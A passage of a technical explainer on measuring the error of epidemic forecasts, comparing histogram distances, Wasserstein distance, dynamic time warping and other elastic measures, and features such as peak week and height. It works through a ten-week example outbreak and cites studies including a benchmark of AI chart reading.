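| Jaccard, on raw counts | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

All six rank the forecasts as MAE and RMSE did, with the flat forecast ahead of the late one. Jaccard distance works on raw counts as well as shares, and on raw counts it still reflects the half-height forecast's missing cases. The other five rows use shares, so they give that forecast a perfect score.

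### Weeks with a share of zero

Many of these formulas break down when a share is zero, and Cha groups them by what goes wrong. Canberra distance and the symmetric chi-squared distance can produce 0/0, and entropy measures can produce 0 × ln 0. Cha sets both expressions to 0, which is harmless. Pearson's chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler divergence can also require division by zero, and for these Cha recommends replacing the zero with a very small value.

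The last remedy, replacing zeros with a small constant, is risky because the result depends on the constant, and the epidemic provides no basis for choosing one. Suppose that a forecast is right except that it predicts no cases in a week that had 5% of them, and spreads that 5% proportionally over the other weeks. If 0.000001 replaces the zero, the forecast's Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.49, lower than that of the late forecast. With a constant a millionth as large, the divergence is 1.18, about the same as that of the very late forecast.

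Leaving the zeros unchanged isn't much better. Morello and colleagues report an infinite average Kullback-Leibler divergence for two of their three methods, because the estimated density was zero where real values occurred. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem because the average of the two shares is positive whenever either share is, and it can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69).

### Which measures behave alike

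Cha also tested how similarly the measures behave on random data. For each distribution, Cha drew 20 random values, sorted them into eight bins and divided the counts by 20. In each trial, Cha used every measure to calculate the distances from one of these distributions to 30 others. Cha then defined the distance between two measures as one minus the absolute correlation between their sets of 30 distances. A tree diagram of these distances between measures, averaged over 30 trials, shows which measures cluster together.

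Measures that are multiples of each other necessarily came out as identical. Some measures were far from the rest of their family, so measures with similar formulas can behave differently. Cosine, Jaccard and Dice, which all use Σpq, came out close to Euclidean distance. Cha attributes this to geometry. Distributions with the same total lie on a small, flat piece of the space of possible curves, where the angle between two distributions is closely related to the straight-line distance between them.

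The clusters are a doubtful guide to epidemic curves. A random histogram has no peak that could be early or late, so two measures could give similar results on random histograms but very different results when a peak is mistimed. The samples are also so small that, if all eight values are equally likely, nearly half of the histograms have an empty bin. The small constant that replaces each zero will then have influenced where Kullback-Leibler and related measures appear in the tree.

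### None of these measures uses the order of the weeks

Cha restricted the survey to histograms whose bins have no order, such as counts of blood groups. All the measures in it have what Cha calls the "shuffling invariant property", meaning that rearranging the bins of both distributions in the same way leaves the distance unchanged. This is sensible for blood groups, but on an epidemic curve none of the measures would account for week 5 coming right before week 6.

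Suppose two forecasts are correct except that each moves 40 cases out of the peak week, one to week 7 and the other to week 10. The observed count is 10 in both weeks, so every measure in Cha's survey gives the two forecasts the same distance, although one misplaces the cases by three weeks and the other by six.

The very late forecast scores worse than the late one on every row of the table because the late forecast overlaps more with the observed outbreak. In week 5, the late forecast's rise crosses the observed fall, so it has the right count of 50, while the very late forecast has only 10. With a delay of five weeks, the forecast and observed outbreaks no longer overlap, so a delay of fifteen weeks would get the same score if the quiet weeks went on for long enough.

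In *Effective Resistance for Pandemics*, Mercier, Scarpino and Moore (2021) tested whether epidemics simulated on a thinned-out network of US commuting still reached each place at about the right time. They rejected Kullback-Leibler divergence because the divergence between two narrow peaks is large whether the peaks are close together or far apart.

### Moving cases along the time axis

Mercier and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases must move along the time axis to turn one distribution into the other. People also call it the earth mover's distance, after the problem of reshaping one pile of earth into another with as little carrying as possible.

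Finding the cheapest way to move things is a hard computation in general, but on a time axis it needs only cumulative shares. Let P(t) be the observed share of cases up to and including week t, and Q(t) the forecast share. Then:

W = Σ |P(t) − Q(t)|

By the end of week 4, 180 observed cases had occurred, but the late forecast had only 50, so at least 130 forecast cases must move to an earlier week across the boundary between weeks 4 and 5. A case that moves three weeks crosses three boundaries, so the total distance in weeks equals the total number of crossings. That total can't be smaller than the sum of the gaps between the two cumulative counts at each boundary. Matching the cases in order, the first forecast case with the first observed case and so on, achieves this minimum.

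| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cases so far | 10 | 30 | 80 | 180 | 230 | 250 | 260 | 270 | 280 | 290 |
| Late forecast so far | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 270 | 280 | 290 |
| Gap | 0 | 10 | 50 | 130 | 130 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 380, and dividing by 290 cases gives 1.31 weeks. The same calculation gives 0 for the half-height forecast, 1.36 weeks for the flat one and 2.62 weeks for the very late one. *A distance metric for multidimensional histograms* uses the same idea, called "match distance", and notes its link with cumulative distributions in one dimension.

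The distance doubles when the delay doubles because each displaced case must move twice as far. The distance per case is less than the two-week delay because both curves contain a steady background of 10 cases a week, or 100 in all, which needs no net movement. The other 190 cases arrive two weeks late, which gives the 380 in the table (190 × 2). For the very late forecast, the total is 190 × 4, or 760. Without the background, the distance per case would equal the delay.

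The late forecast now scores only slightly better than the flat one. Under the Wasserstein distance, the flat forecast is about as bad as a forecast of the right shape that runs two weeks late, so it would score better than one that runs three weeks late. The distance therefore doesn't always rank a forecast with no epidemic in it last.

Another version squares the distance each case moves, averages the squares and takes the square root. It gives 1.51 weeks for the late forecast, 1.71 for the flat one and 2.92 for the very late one. The gap between the late and flat forecasts widens because some of the flat forecast's cases have to move three weeks, and squaring gives those long moves more weight.

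### Transport distances on real epidemic curves

James, Menzies and Bondell (2021), in *Comparing the dynamics of COVID-19 infection and mortality*, applied the plain version to the states of the US, India and Brazil. They divided each state's daily cases by its total from February 2020 to May 2021 and calculated the distance between every pair of states in a country. The average distance was 27 days in the US, 30 in Brazil and 40 in India. For deaths, it was 44 days in the US, 35 in Brazil and 55 in India. Brazil's states therefore differed less than US states in the timing of deaths, but more in the timing of cases.

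They chose the Wasserstein distance partly because states may report cases on different days. If one state reports on Mondays and Wednesdays and another on Tuesdays and Thursdays, the city block distance between their daily shares of cases is 2, the maximum, even if the epidemics are the same. The Wasserstein distance in this example is about one day.

That robustness holds only for small shifts. Adding the batch of 200 old cases in week 9 that distorted RMSE raises the observed total to 490 and changes every observed share. The distance rises from 0 to 1.86 weeks for the half-height forecast, stays at 1.31 for the late one, and falls to 1.25 for the very late one and 1.01 for the flat one. From best to worst, the ranking is now flat, very late, late, half-height, so the forecast that had perfect timing comes last. A large batch in the wrong week can badly distort the Wasserstein distance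 because it puts many cases far from the real peak.

Tripoli, Santoro and Masak (2026), in *Amplitude-Phase Analysis of the COVID-19 Point Process and the Early Countermeasures*, kept size and timing as two separate results. They described the first wave in each US state by its total number of infections per person and by a distribution over 120 days, and analysed the distributions with the squared version. States that imposed restrictions earlier tended to have flatter curves, but the researchers found no significant link between restrictions and the total number of infections. An analysis of weekly differences would have mixed the two results together. (These are associations between states, so they don't show that the restrictions flattened the curves.)

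Their method began each state's 120-day period 21 days before its infections passed 10 per million people, so a state that the epidemic reached a month later also had a period that started a month later. This is reasonable for comparing states, but it would need to change for a forecast. If an analyst set the start dates of the forecast and observed curves in the same way, most of a two-week delay between them would disappear before the measurement started.

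These studies show that the calculation works on real epidemic curves and gives a result measured in days. None of them scores forecasts against surveillance data or shows that forecasters or health departments would make better decisions by using the calculation.

### Putting the size back

Dividing by the total causes problems besides giving the half-height forecast a perfect score. A forecast of no cases has no distribution, because its shares are 0/0. Mercier and colleagues had a similar problem when an epidemic never reached a place in one of their two sets of simulations, and they set the distance to the full length of the simulation, the largest possible. The approach also works poorly for short forecasts and really needs a complete season. If a three-week forecast is 50, 100 and 200 cases and the observed counts are 100, 200 and 400, the distance is zero, though the forecast missed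 half the cases in a growing epidemic.

The simplest repair is to add a separate term for the difference in totals. In *Malaria intensity in Colombia by regions and populations*, Feged-Rivadeneira and colleagues (2018) compared the weeks in which Colombian municipalities had malaria outbreaks, and added a term for the difference in the number of outbreak weeks. Without it, a place with one outbreak week and a place with many would count as having the same total, which they thought clearly wrong.

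Such a term needs a weight. Suppose an analyst adds λ weeks for every 100% error in the total. The half-height forecast then scores 0.5λ, and the other three keep their scores because their totals are right. The half-height forecast comes first with λ = 2, where it scores 1.0, but falls behind both the late and the flat forecasts with λ = 3, where it scores 1.5. The Wasserstein distance doesn't determine λ, so the analyst has to decide how many weeks of delay are as bad as missing half the cases.

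Magyar and Sambridge (2023), in *Hydrological objective functions and ensemble averaging with the Wasserstein distance*, tested this kind of repair on hydrographs, which plot a river's flow over time. They generated flows from a model with three known settings, added timing errors to the rainfall data, and tried to recover the settings by minimising different distances. Across 500 random rainfall events, the squared Wasserstein distance with a penalty for a mismatch in total flow came closer to the true settings than RMSE did, and its results varied less. In the example they show, RMSE led to peaks that were too low and flows that went on too long, for the same reason that it ranks the flat forecast ahead of the late one.

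Weights of 10 and 100 on the total led to nearly the same model settings in that test. Magyar and Sambridge explain that one setting controlled only the total and the other two controlled only the shape, so improving one never worsened the other. The choice of weight does matter when ranking finished forecasts. The test also favoured the Wasserstein distance, because they had introduced only timing errors.

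Their second repair, a form of unbalanced transport, avoids the weight and allows the two totals to differ. They line up the points where each curve reaches half its total, match the flow outwards from there, and send whatever is left over to the start or end of the period. They found that this recovered the model settings less well than the version with a penalty, but better than RMSE.

On the ten-week outbreak, this repair gives some odd results. With plain distances instead of squares, and weeks 1 and 10 as the two ends, the half-height forecast scores 457.5 case-weeks, where one case-week is one case moved by one week. The late forecast scores 380, the flat one 393 and the very late one 760. About a third of the half-height forecast's score comes from moving cases it had put in the right weeks, because lining up the halfway points matches all its cases with the middle half of the observed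 cases, which fell in weeks 3 to 5.

The rest of the distance depends on where the data begin and end. If the record started five weeks earlier, with no cases in the extra weeks, the half-height forecast would have a distance of 820 case-weeks and rank below the very late one, even though neither the epidemic nor the forecasts had changed.

Weather forecasters have tried a more flexible kind of unbalanced transport on maps of rainfall. *Examining Entropic Unbalanced Optimal Transport and Sinkhorn Divergences for Spatial Forecast Verification* (2024) tested it on a standard set of cases and found that it handled the double penalty well and agreed, on average, with experts' judgements of the forecasts. Researchers could run a similar test for epidemic forecasts by asking epidemiologists to rank pairs of curves by eye and checking which distance best matches their rankings.

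## Lining the curves up in time before comparing them

Moving the late forecast two weeks earlier would make it match the observed curve exactly, but no shift in time would make the flat forecast match. Mean absolute error (MAE) doesn't reflect this difference and is lower for the flat forecast.

Knowing that a forecast only needs shifting can be useful during an outbreak. The observed counts for the first three weeks are 10, 20 and 50, and the late forecast has the same numbers in weeks 3 to 5. A planner who notices the match can shift the forecast two weeks earlier and read off the next three counts, 100, 50 and 20. With real data, late reports would blur the match. A forecast with the right shape at the wrong time also suggests to modellers that they need to fix the model's start date rather than its transmission rate. A steady lag can also mean the two curves use different types of date.

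This is the best case for lining two curves up before comparing them. Aligning them doesn't help a hospital that relied on the forecast dates, though, so the analyst still has to decide how much to penalize the timing error.

### Sliding one curve along the other

The simplest way to align two curves is to shift one of them by a whole number of weeks. Paparrizos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Time-Series Distance Measures*, call this a sliding measure: it calculates a week-by-week distance for every possible shift and keeps the smallest. With MAE as the week-by-week distance, the result for a shift of s weeks is

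d(s) = (1/n) Σ |x(t + s) − y(t)|

where the sum covers the n weeks in which the shifted curves overlap. The best s is an estimate of the delay, so the analyst gets a timing error in weeks and a remaining error in cases.

A related method looks for the shift at which the curves have the highest cross-correlation, the sum of the products of their weekly values. The shape-based distance is one minus the highest cross-correlation, after dividing by the sizes of the two curves:

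SBD = 1 − max over s of [Σ x(t + s) y(t)] / √[Σ x(t)² · Σ y(t)²]

Weeks beyond the end of a curve count as zero. The table uses raw counts. Analysts often standardise both curves first, but the flat forecast can't be standardised because it has no variation.

| Measure | Half-height | Flat | Late | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest MAE, shifts of up to 4 weeks | 14.5 | 17.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Best shift for MAE (weeks) | 0 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
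| Shape-based distance | 0 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Both measures rank the flat forecast last, which none of the week-by-week errors measured in cases did. The shape-based distance ignores size, as correlation does, so it gives the half-height forecast a perfect score.

The flat forecast's best shift of −4 weeks is meaningless, because a flat line has no timing. Sliding it four weeks leaves the first four observed weeks, including the peak, with no forecast to compare against, and the average error over the other six is lower. With no limit on the shift, the half-height forecast's error falls from 14.5 to 2.5 cases, because its first two weeks happen to resemble the last two of the outbreak. An analyst therefore has to set a maximum shift or a minimum overlap.

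A single shift also can't describe a forecast that is late in one part of the season and on time in another. If an epidemic starts to rise two weeks earlier than forecast but ends on the forecast date, shifting the whole forecast two weeks earlier aligns the rise but puts the end two weeks too early. Elastic measures let the delay vary from week to week.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is the oldest and most popular elastic measure. Engineers developed it around 1970 to compare recordings of speech, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. It matches the weeks of one curve with the weeks of the other under three rules:

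- Every week has at least one partner, and may have several.
- The first weeks are partners, and so are the last weeks.
- Matches never cross. If observed week 4 goes with forecast week 6, observed week 5 can't go with forecast week 5.

The cost of a matching is the sum of the differences between partners, and DTW is the lowest cost that any permitted matching can achieve. Even two ten-week curves allow more than a million matchings, but a table makes it unnecessary to try them all. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of matching the first i observed weeks with the first j forecast weeks. Then:

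D(i, j) = |y(i) − x(j)| + the smallest of D(i − 1, j − 1), D(i − 1, j) and D(i, j − 1)

The three options correspond to moving on by a week in both curves, in the observed curve only, or in the forecast only. The table starts from D(1, 1) = |y(1) − x(1)|, and cells in the first row and column have only one neighbour to build on. Paparrizos and colleagues use squared differences, but absolute ones keep the result in cases. For the first four observed weeks and the first six weeks of the late forecast, the table is:

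| Observed | Late wk 1: 10 | Wk 2: 10 | Wk 3: 10 | Wk 4: 20 | Wk 5: 50 | Wk 6: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wk 1: 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 140 |
| Wk 2: 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 110 |
| Wk 3: 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Wk 4: 100 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 110 | 50 | 0 |

For example, the cell for observed week 3 and forecast week 4 contains 30, which is the difference between 50 and 20 (30) plus the smallest neighbouring value (0).

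Backtracking recovers the matching by starting in the last cell and repeatedly stepping back to the neighbour that supplied the minimum. Here the path runs diagonally from the bottom right corner up to the cell for observed week 1 and forecast week 3, then left along the row of zeros. Observed week 1 is therefore matched to the first three forecast weeks, and the observed peak in week 4 is matched to the forecast peak in week 6. The matching gives an estimate of the delay at each stage of the outbreak, which the DTW distance leaves out.

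Completing the table for all ten weeks gives a DTW distance of 0 for the late forecast, 40 for the very late one, 85 for the half-height one and 226 for the flat one. Without warping, the total absolute errors are 260, 360, 145 and 226.

The very late forecast gets 40 only because the record stops in week 10. Its count in that week is 20, and the last four observed weeks, each with 10 cases, have no later forecast week to match. If both curves had one more week with 10 cases, the distance would be 0. With enough quiet weeks at both ends, DTW gives a perfect score to a forecast of the right shape however late it is. (A forecaster who is unsure of the peak week can take advantage of this, which matters for the later question of what a mistimed peak should cost.)

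Warping removes 60 of the half-height forecast's 145 cases of error, even though its timing was perfect. DTW matches the forecast peak of 50 with the observed peak of 100 and with the observed 50s in the weeks before and after, so it treats part of a magnitude error as a timing error. Warping doesn't reduce the flat forecast's error because every week in that forecast is the same.

Filling in the table takes time proportional to the product of the two curves' lengths. Two 52-week seasons need 2,704 cells, which a computer fills almost instantly. Paparrizos and colleagues report that elastic measures often take ten to a thousand times as long as Euclidean distance in large collections, so speed matters more for searching archives of past outbreaks than for scoring forecasts.

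### Limiting the warping

A common way to stop DTW from matching weeks that are far apart is to set a window, also called a Sakoe-Chiba band. With a window of b weeks, DTW can match a week only to weeks up to b weeks earlier or later. *Exact and Heuristic Approaches to Speeding Up the MSM Time Series Distance* (Holznigenkemper, Komusiewicz and Seeger, 2023) describes the band as a strip around the diagonal of the table. When b is 0, only the diagonal is left, and each week is again compared with the same week in the other curve.

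| Window | Half-height | Flat | Late | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 145 | 226 | 260 | 360 |
| 1 week | 85 | 226 | 180 | 350 |
| 2 weeks | 85 | 226 | 0 | 280 |
| None | 85 | 226 | 0 | 40 |

The choice of window changes the ranking. With a one-week window, the half-height forecast is best and the late one second. With two weeks, the late forecast has a perfect score and the very late one ranks below the flat one. With no window, the very late forecast moves up to second. The epidemic curves don't determine which ranking is right, so the analyst has to decide how late a forecast can be before it is penalized.

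A window also creates a sharp threshold. Under the two-week window, a forecast of the right shape has a distance of zero if it is two weeks late but 180 cases if it is three weeks late. There is no obvious public health reason for such a jump. Even with a window, DTW still understates magnitude errors, since a one-week window is enough to reduce the half-height forecast's distance to 85.

The Itakura parallelogram also limits warping, but it allows more in the middle of the series than at the ends, so the same delay could be penalized more for an early peak than for a mid-season one. Weighted DTW multiplies the difference between two matched values by a weight that depends on how many weeks apart they are. This removes the threshold, but equal values still add nothing to the total, however far apart they are, because their difference is zero.

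### Why DTW is not a metric

DTW is symmetric, but it fails the other two conditions for a metric. It gives a distance of zero between the observed curve and the late forecast, even though they differ. It also violates the triangle inequality. *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* (Marteau, 2007) gives an example with the series [1], [1, 2] and [1, 2, 2]. The distance from the first to the second is 1 and the distance from the second to the third is 0, but the distance from the first to the third is 2, because the single 1 has to match both 2s.

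The same happens in the ten-week outbreak. The distance from the observed curve to the late forecast is 0, and the distance from the late forecast to the very late one is 20. But the direct distance from the observed curve to the very late forecast is 40, twice the sum of the other two.

Under DTW, a data revision can change a forecast's distance by more than the distance between the old and revised curves, which cannot happen with a metric. Suppose a health authority first published a curve identical to the late forecast, then corrected the dates and published the observed curve. The DTW distance between the two versions is 0, but the revision doubles the very late forecast's distance from 20 to 40.

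### Charging for the warping

Several elastic measures correct these faults by adding a penalty for stretching the time axis. They are based on edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. The penalty makes most of these measures metrics.

Edit distance with real penalty (ERP) lets an analyst leave a week without a partner, at a cost equal to the difference between its count and a fixed value g, usually 0. Its recurrence is:

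C(i, j) = the smallest of
- C(i − 1, j − 1) + |x(i) − y(j)|, which matches the two weeks
- C(i − 1, j) + |x(i) − g|, which skips a forecast week
- C(i, j − 1) + |y(j) − g|, which skips an observed week

Aligning the late forecast means skipping two quiet weeks at the start of the forecast and two at the end of the observed curve. Each skipped week has 10 cases, so the forecast scores 40. The very late forecast needs twice as many skipped weeks and scores 80. The half-height forecast keeps its full error of 145, because with g = 0 the distance cannot be smaller than the difference between the two curves' total case counts. The flat forecast scores 226. From best to worst, the ranking is late, very late, half-height, flat, and the penalty for lateness grows steadily with the delay.

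This result depends on the 10 background cases a week. If both curves had 10 fewer cases in every week, the quiet weeks would have zero cases, and skipping them would add nothing to the distance. Both late forecasts would then score 0, as they would under DTW with a long enough record. Many diseases disappear in the off season, so this would happen often with real data. ERP would then also not be a metric, because it would put different curves at distance zero.

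Move-split-merge (MSM) avoids this problem by adding a fixed penalty c for each stretch, whatever the count. A move changes a value and adds the size of the change to the distance. A split turns one week into two consecutive weeks with the same count, and a merge turns two neighbouring weeks with equal counts into one. As *Elastic Similarity and Distance Measures for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) explains, adding the same constant to both series leaves the MSM distance unchanged, which isn't true of ERP.

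Holznigenkemper and colleagues give the recurrence. Matching two weeks costs the difference between them, as in ERP. Merging costs

- c, if x(i) lies between x(i − 1) and y(j)
- c plus the distance from x(i) to the nearer of those two values, otherwise

and splitting follows the same rule with the two series exchanged. The extra charge covers the move that makes two neighbours equal before they merge.

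Turning the observed curve into the late forecast means splitting week 1 twice and merging the last four weeks into two, which gives a distance of 4c. When c is 10 cases, the late forecast scores 40 and the very late one 90. When c is 40 cases, the late forecast scores 160, worse than the half-height forecast's 145. The late forecast becomes the worse of these two when c exceeds about 36 cases, so choosing c means deciding how many misplaced cases are as bad as a week of delay.

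Marteau's time warp edit distance (TWED) makes the cost depend on the dates. A window either permits a match or forbids it, whereas Marteau compares the time axis to a spring, which takes more effort the further it is stretched. If weeks i and j become partners, the cost is

|x(i) − y(j)| + |x(i − 1) − y(j − 1)| + 2γ|i − j|

for weekly data. The parameter γ is called the stiffness. The formula includes the previous week's difference because TWED matches the line segments between successive points. Deleting a week costs the change from the week before it, plus γ, plus a gap penalty λ.

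For small values of γ and λ, the late forecast scores 28γ + 4λ and the very late one 10 + 48γ + 8λ. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, these come to 28 and 58. Most of the distance comes from matching each week of the outbreak to a week two or four weeks away. *Time Warp Edit Distance* (2008), the companion paper, proves that TWED is a metric. It also shows that the distance never falls when γ or λ rises, and that for curves of equal length it is at most twice the distance without warping. Raising the stiffness therefore can't increase the penalty for a delay without limit.

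Soft-DTW replaces the single matching that gives the smallest distance in DTW with a smooth combination of all possible matchings, so that small changes in a curve produce smooth changes in the distance, which helps when fitting models. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* uses soft-DTW to compare past growth rates in 305 US hospital regions and find regions with similar epidemics.

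### EpiCurveSimilarity

Most tests of elastic measures evaluate how well they sort time series into categories, rather than how well they score forecasts. The most relevant exception is a measure designed for epidemic curves. *EpiCurveBench* (Berkane and Majumder, 2026) uses it to test how accurately AI models can read the numbers from a picture of an epidemic curve. Health agencies often publish curves only as images in PDF reports, and copying a complicated one by hand can take three hours.

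Their benchmark, EpiCurveBench, contains 1,000 published charts covering 14 diseases, 37 countries and the years 1849 to 2025. The sources supplied the numbers for 900 of them, and annotators read the values off the other 100 charts by hand. The sample is lopsided, with 775 charts from the United States and a large majority showing influenza, COVID-19 or RSV.

Older scores for chart reading match each value by its label, so a curve that is correct but one day late counts as mostly wrong. On one such chart, a common score of this type gave 46.5%, while Berkane and Majumder's measure, EpiCurveSimilarity, gave 95.2%.

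EpiCurveSimilarity adapts ERP. Let p(1) to p(M) be the values that the model read and t(1) to t(N) the true ones. The recurrence is:

C(i, j) = the smallest of
- C(i − 1, j − 1) + d(i, j), which matches two points
- C(i − 1, j) + λ, which skips a point in the reading
- C(i, j − 1) + λ, which skips a true point

with C(0, 0) = 0, C(i, 0) = iλ and C(0, j) = jλ. The gap penalty λ is 1. The match cost d(i, j) is the absolute difference between the two values divided by the range of the y-axis, but if this exceeds 0.01, the cost becomes 1. A value within 1% of the range therefore costs almost nothing, and any other value counts as entirely wrong. The final score is

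1 − C(M, N) / (number of matches + number of gaps)

so a perfect reading gets 100%. When a chart shows several curves, the program first pairs them by the similarity of their labels, and a true curve without a partner scores zero.

EpiCurveSimilarity differs from DTW mainly in its gap penalty. Suppose a model reads the first seven weeks of the ten-week outbreak correctly and then stops. The week 7 value and the three missing values are all 10, so DTW matches the missing weeks with week 7 and gives a distance of 0. EpiCurveSimilarity counts seven correct matches and three gaps, for a score of 70%.

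Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.3%, the highest of the six systems tested, while two human annotators agreed with each other at 90.9%. DTW, converted to a percentage with the same 1% rule, ranked the four general-purpose models in the same order as EpiCurveSimilarity did, so aligning the curves at all mattered more for ranking those models than the gap penalty did.

To see whether the penalty added anything, Berkane and Majumder checked which measure better predicted errors in quantities that epidemiologists use. For each curve that one of the four models had read, they calculated the percentage errors in the total and the peak size, and the number of positions between the true peak and the one in the reading. They also correlated the logarithms of the true and extracted values during the rise to the peak, as a measure of growth-rate fidelity. The rank correlations with the two scores were:

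| Quantity | EpiCurveSimilarity | DTW | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in total | −0.58 | −0.38 | 944 |
| Error in peak timing | −0.51 | −0.15 | 10,512 |
| Error in peak size | −0.29 | −0.08 | 7,484 |
| Growth-rate fidelity | +0.19 | +0.08 | 4,862 |

The correlations have the expected signs, since a higher score should go with smaller errors and a better growth rate. EpiCurveSimilarity has the stronger correlation in every row, by a factor of 1.5 to 3.6. Berkane and Majumder attribute this to truncated readings, which DTW can stretch to fit.

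The advantage for peak timing comes partly from measuring the peak's position by counting points. A reading that leaves out ten days before the peak puts it ten places too early, and the gap penalty also counts those ten missing points. The correlations of −0.29 and +0.19 are also fairly weak. Still, the comparison covers thousands of readings of real epidemic curves and tests the measures against quantities that matter to epidemiologists.

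### What would have to change for forecasts

Models often truncate the series when they read a chart with hundreds of points, but forecasts are rarely truncated. A forecast for the rest of the season has a number for every remaining week, and its dates are known. The flaw that made DTW do badly in this test would therefore rarely arise when scoring forecasts, and the results don't show that EpiCurveSimilarity would beat DTW at that task.

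Using EpiCurveSimilarity to score forecasts would require dropping its 1% tolerance. The tolerance suits chart reading, where the right answer is printed on the page, but hardly any forecast comes within 1% of the axis range. In the ten-week outbreak, with an axis from 0 to 100, the tolerance is one case. A forecast that was two cases too high in every week would be very good, but EpiCurveSimilarity would give it 0%, the same as the flat forecast, while giving the late forecast 67%.

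Berkane and Majumder tested 16 combinations of settings, with tolerances from 0.1% to 10% and gap penalties from 0.25 to 4, and the order of the four models stayed the same in 15 of them. The scores changed a lot, however, and Gemini's rose from 52.3% to 75.7% when the tolerance was 10%. Even at that tolerance, a forecast of 85 cases at a peak of 100 would score no better than a forecast of zero.

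An obvious fix is to make the penalty for an error grow with its size, as in ERP. The gap penalty, λ, then needs to change too. If λ is 1, each gap counts as much as an error of 100 cases, so the four gaps needed to align the late forecast would add as much to the distance as 400 misplaced cases. Leaving the forecast unaligned adds only 260, so the measure would go back to comparing the curves week by week. Aligning the late forecast gives a smaller distance only if λ is below 0.65.

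The score can also be ambiguous when the delay is long. For the very late forecast, leaving the weeks where they are produces eight wrong values, and shifting by four weeks produces eight gaps. Both alignments have a total penalty of 8, but the first is ten positions long and the second is fourteen, so the score is 20% or 43% depending on which one the program picks. Dividing the penalty by a fixed number, such as the number of weeks in the season, would remove the ambiguity.

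Since forecast dates are known, a measure for forecasts could also penalize each week of displacement, as TWED does, instead of inferring delays from gaps. Researchers would need to test it on real forecasts and final surveillance data. Researchers in Sweden have tried plain DTW in an evaluation of epidemic forecasts, which the next section covers. Berkane and Majumder's test could serve as a model, but if a good distance is one that predicts errors in the total, the peak week and the peak size, a health department could simply report those three errors.

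## Comparing peaks, onsets and totals

A hospital preparing for influenza needs to know how many patients to expect in the worst week and when that week will come. An analyst can assess a forecast on both by comparing its peak height and peak week directly with the observed ones. An average error over thirty weeks doesn't show how far off the forecast was on either.

Hyder, Buckeridge and Leung (2013), in *Predictive Validation of an Influenza Spread Model*, explain which decisions depend on an epidemic's size, timing and duration. The expected size guides how much vaccine to produce and stockpile. Officials use the timing to decide when to start and finish vaccination campaigns in schools and hospitals. Duration matters for any measure that must continue until the epidemic ends, and an epidemic that lasts longer than forecast can exhaust a budget planned for fixed dates.

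Public health agencies also state their expectations this way. In August 2025, the CDC predicted that combined hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV would peak within 20% of the previous season's peak. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, weekly admissions peaked at 16.6 per 100,000 people, 15% below the previous season's 19.5, so the prediction was right. For COVID-19 alone, the agency's model predicted the date of the winter peak to within about a week but overestimated its height. A single distance between the forecast and observed COVID-19 curves would have combined the accurate timing and the overestimated height into one number.

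Tabataba and colleagues similarly object that general distance functions compare two series of numbers without accounting for what the numbers mean to an epidemiologist. They suggest that errors in the features could be a better criterion. They add that earlier evaluations rarely checked whether a method that predicted one feature well also predicted the others well.

### Defining the features

Tabataba and colleagues collected the usual features and gave each a formula:

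- Peak height is the largest weekly count, and the peak week is the week in which it occurs.
- Take-off is the first week in which the curve rises faster than a threshold. The slope over Δ weeks is s(t) = [x(t + Δ) − x(t)] / Δ. They set Δ to two weeks and the threshold to 150 cases per week, and recorded both the week and the slope.
- The season starts in the week when influenza's share of visits to the doctor rises above a baseline. The CDC's baseline is the average share in the quiet weeks of the previous three seasons, plus two standard deviations.
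- Intensity duration is the number of weeks, usually consecutive, with more cases than a threshold.
- Speed is the slope of a straight line from the start of the curve to its peak: (peak height − first count) / (peak week − first week).
- The attack rate is the number of people infected during the season divided by the population at its start. It can also describe a single age group.

Surveillance data miss many infections, so a forecaster can usually check only the total number of reported cases. The secondary attack rate, the share of the first patients' contacts who become infected, can't be calculated from an epidemic curve because it requires data on households.

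The ten-week outbreak needs its own thresholds. In the table, the season starts in the first week with more than 15 cases, take-off requires a two-week slope above 15 cases per week, and duration is the number of weeks with more than 30 cases.

| Feature | Observed | Half-height | Flat | Late | Very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak week | 4 | 4 | none | 6 | 8 |
| Peak height | 100 | 50 | 29 | 100 | 100 |
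| Season start (week) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Take-off (week) | 1 | 2 | none | 3 | 5 |
| Duration (weeks) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Speed (cases per week) | 30 | 15 | undefined | 18 | 12.9 |
| Total cases | 290 | 145 | 290 | 290 | 290 |

The late forecast has the correct height, duration and total, but every date is two weeks late. A planner can see this error at once from these measures, but couldn't identify it from an MAE of 26.

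Some of the other entries are misleading. The half-height forecast has perfect timing, but its season seems to start a week late because a lower curve takes longer to reach the threshold of 15 cases, so a magnitude error appears as a timing error. The opposite happens with speed. The late forecast rises exactly as steeply as the observed curve, but its speed is 18 instead of 30 because the line to its peak also crosses two extra quiet weeks.

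Defining the start as the first week above 15% of each curve's own peak would put the half-height forecast's start back in week 2. But nobody can apply that rule to the observed curve until its peak has passed. A threshold relative to the peak is also a poor guide to when a hospital will run out of beds, because that happens at a fixed number of patients.

### When a feature moves or disappears

The flat forecast never exceeds a threshold of 30 cases but exceeds a threshold of 25 in all ten weeks. The observed outbreak exceeds each threshold in three weeks.

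Real thresholds can also leave a season without an onset or duration to compare. In the 2013–14 influenza season, which Tabataba and colleagues studied, two of the ten US regions never exceeded 1,000 cases in a week, so they had no intensity duration. One of those two also had no take-off, and in a third region the season never officially started. Elsewhere, a take-off occurred but two of the six forecasting methods didn't predict one. A forecast that misses an event entirely has no error in weeks, so the team had to devise a penalty and gave both methods a rank of 7, although only six methods were compared.

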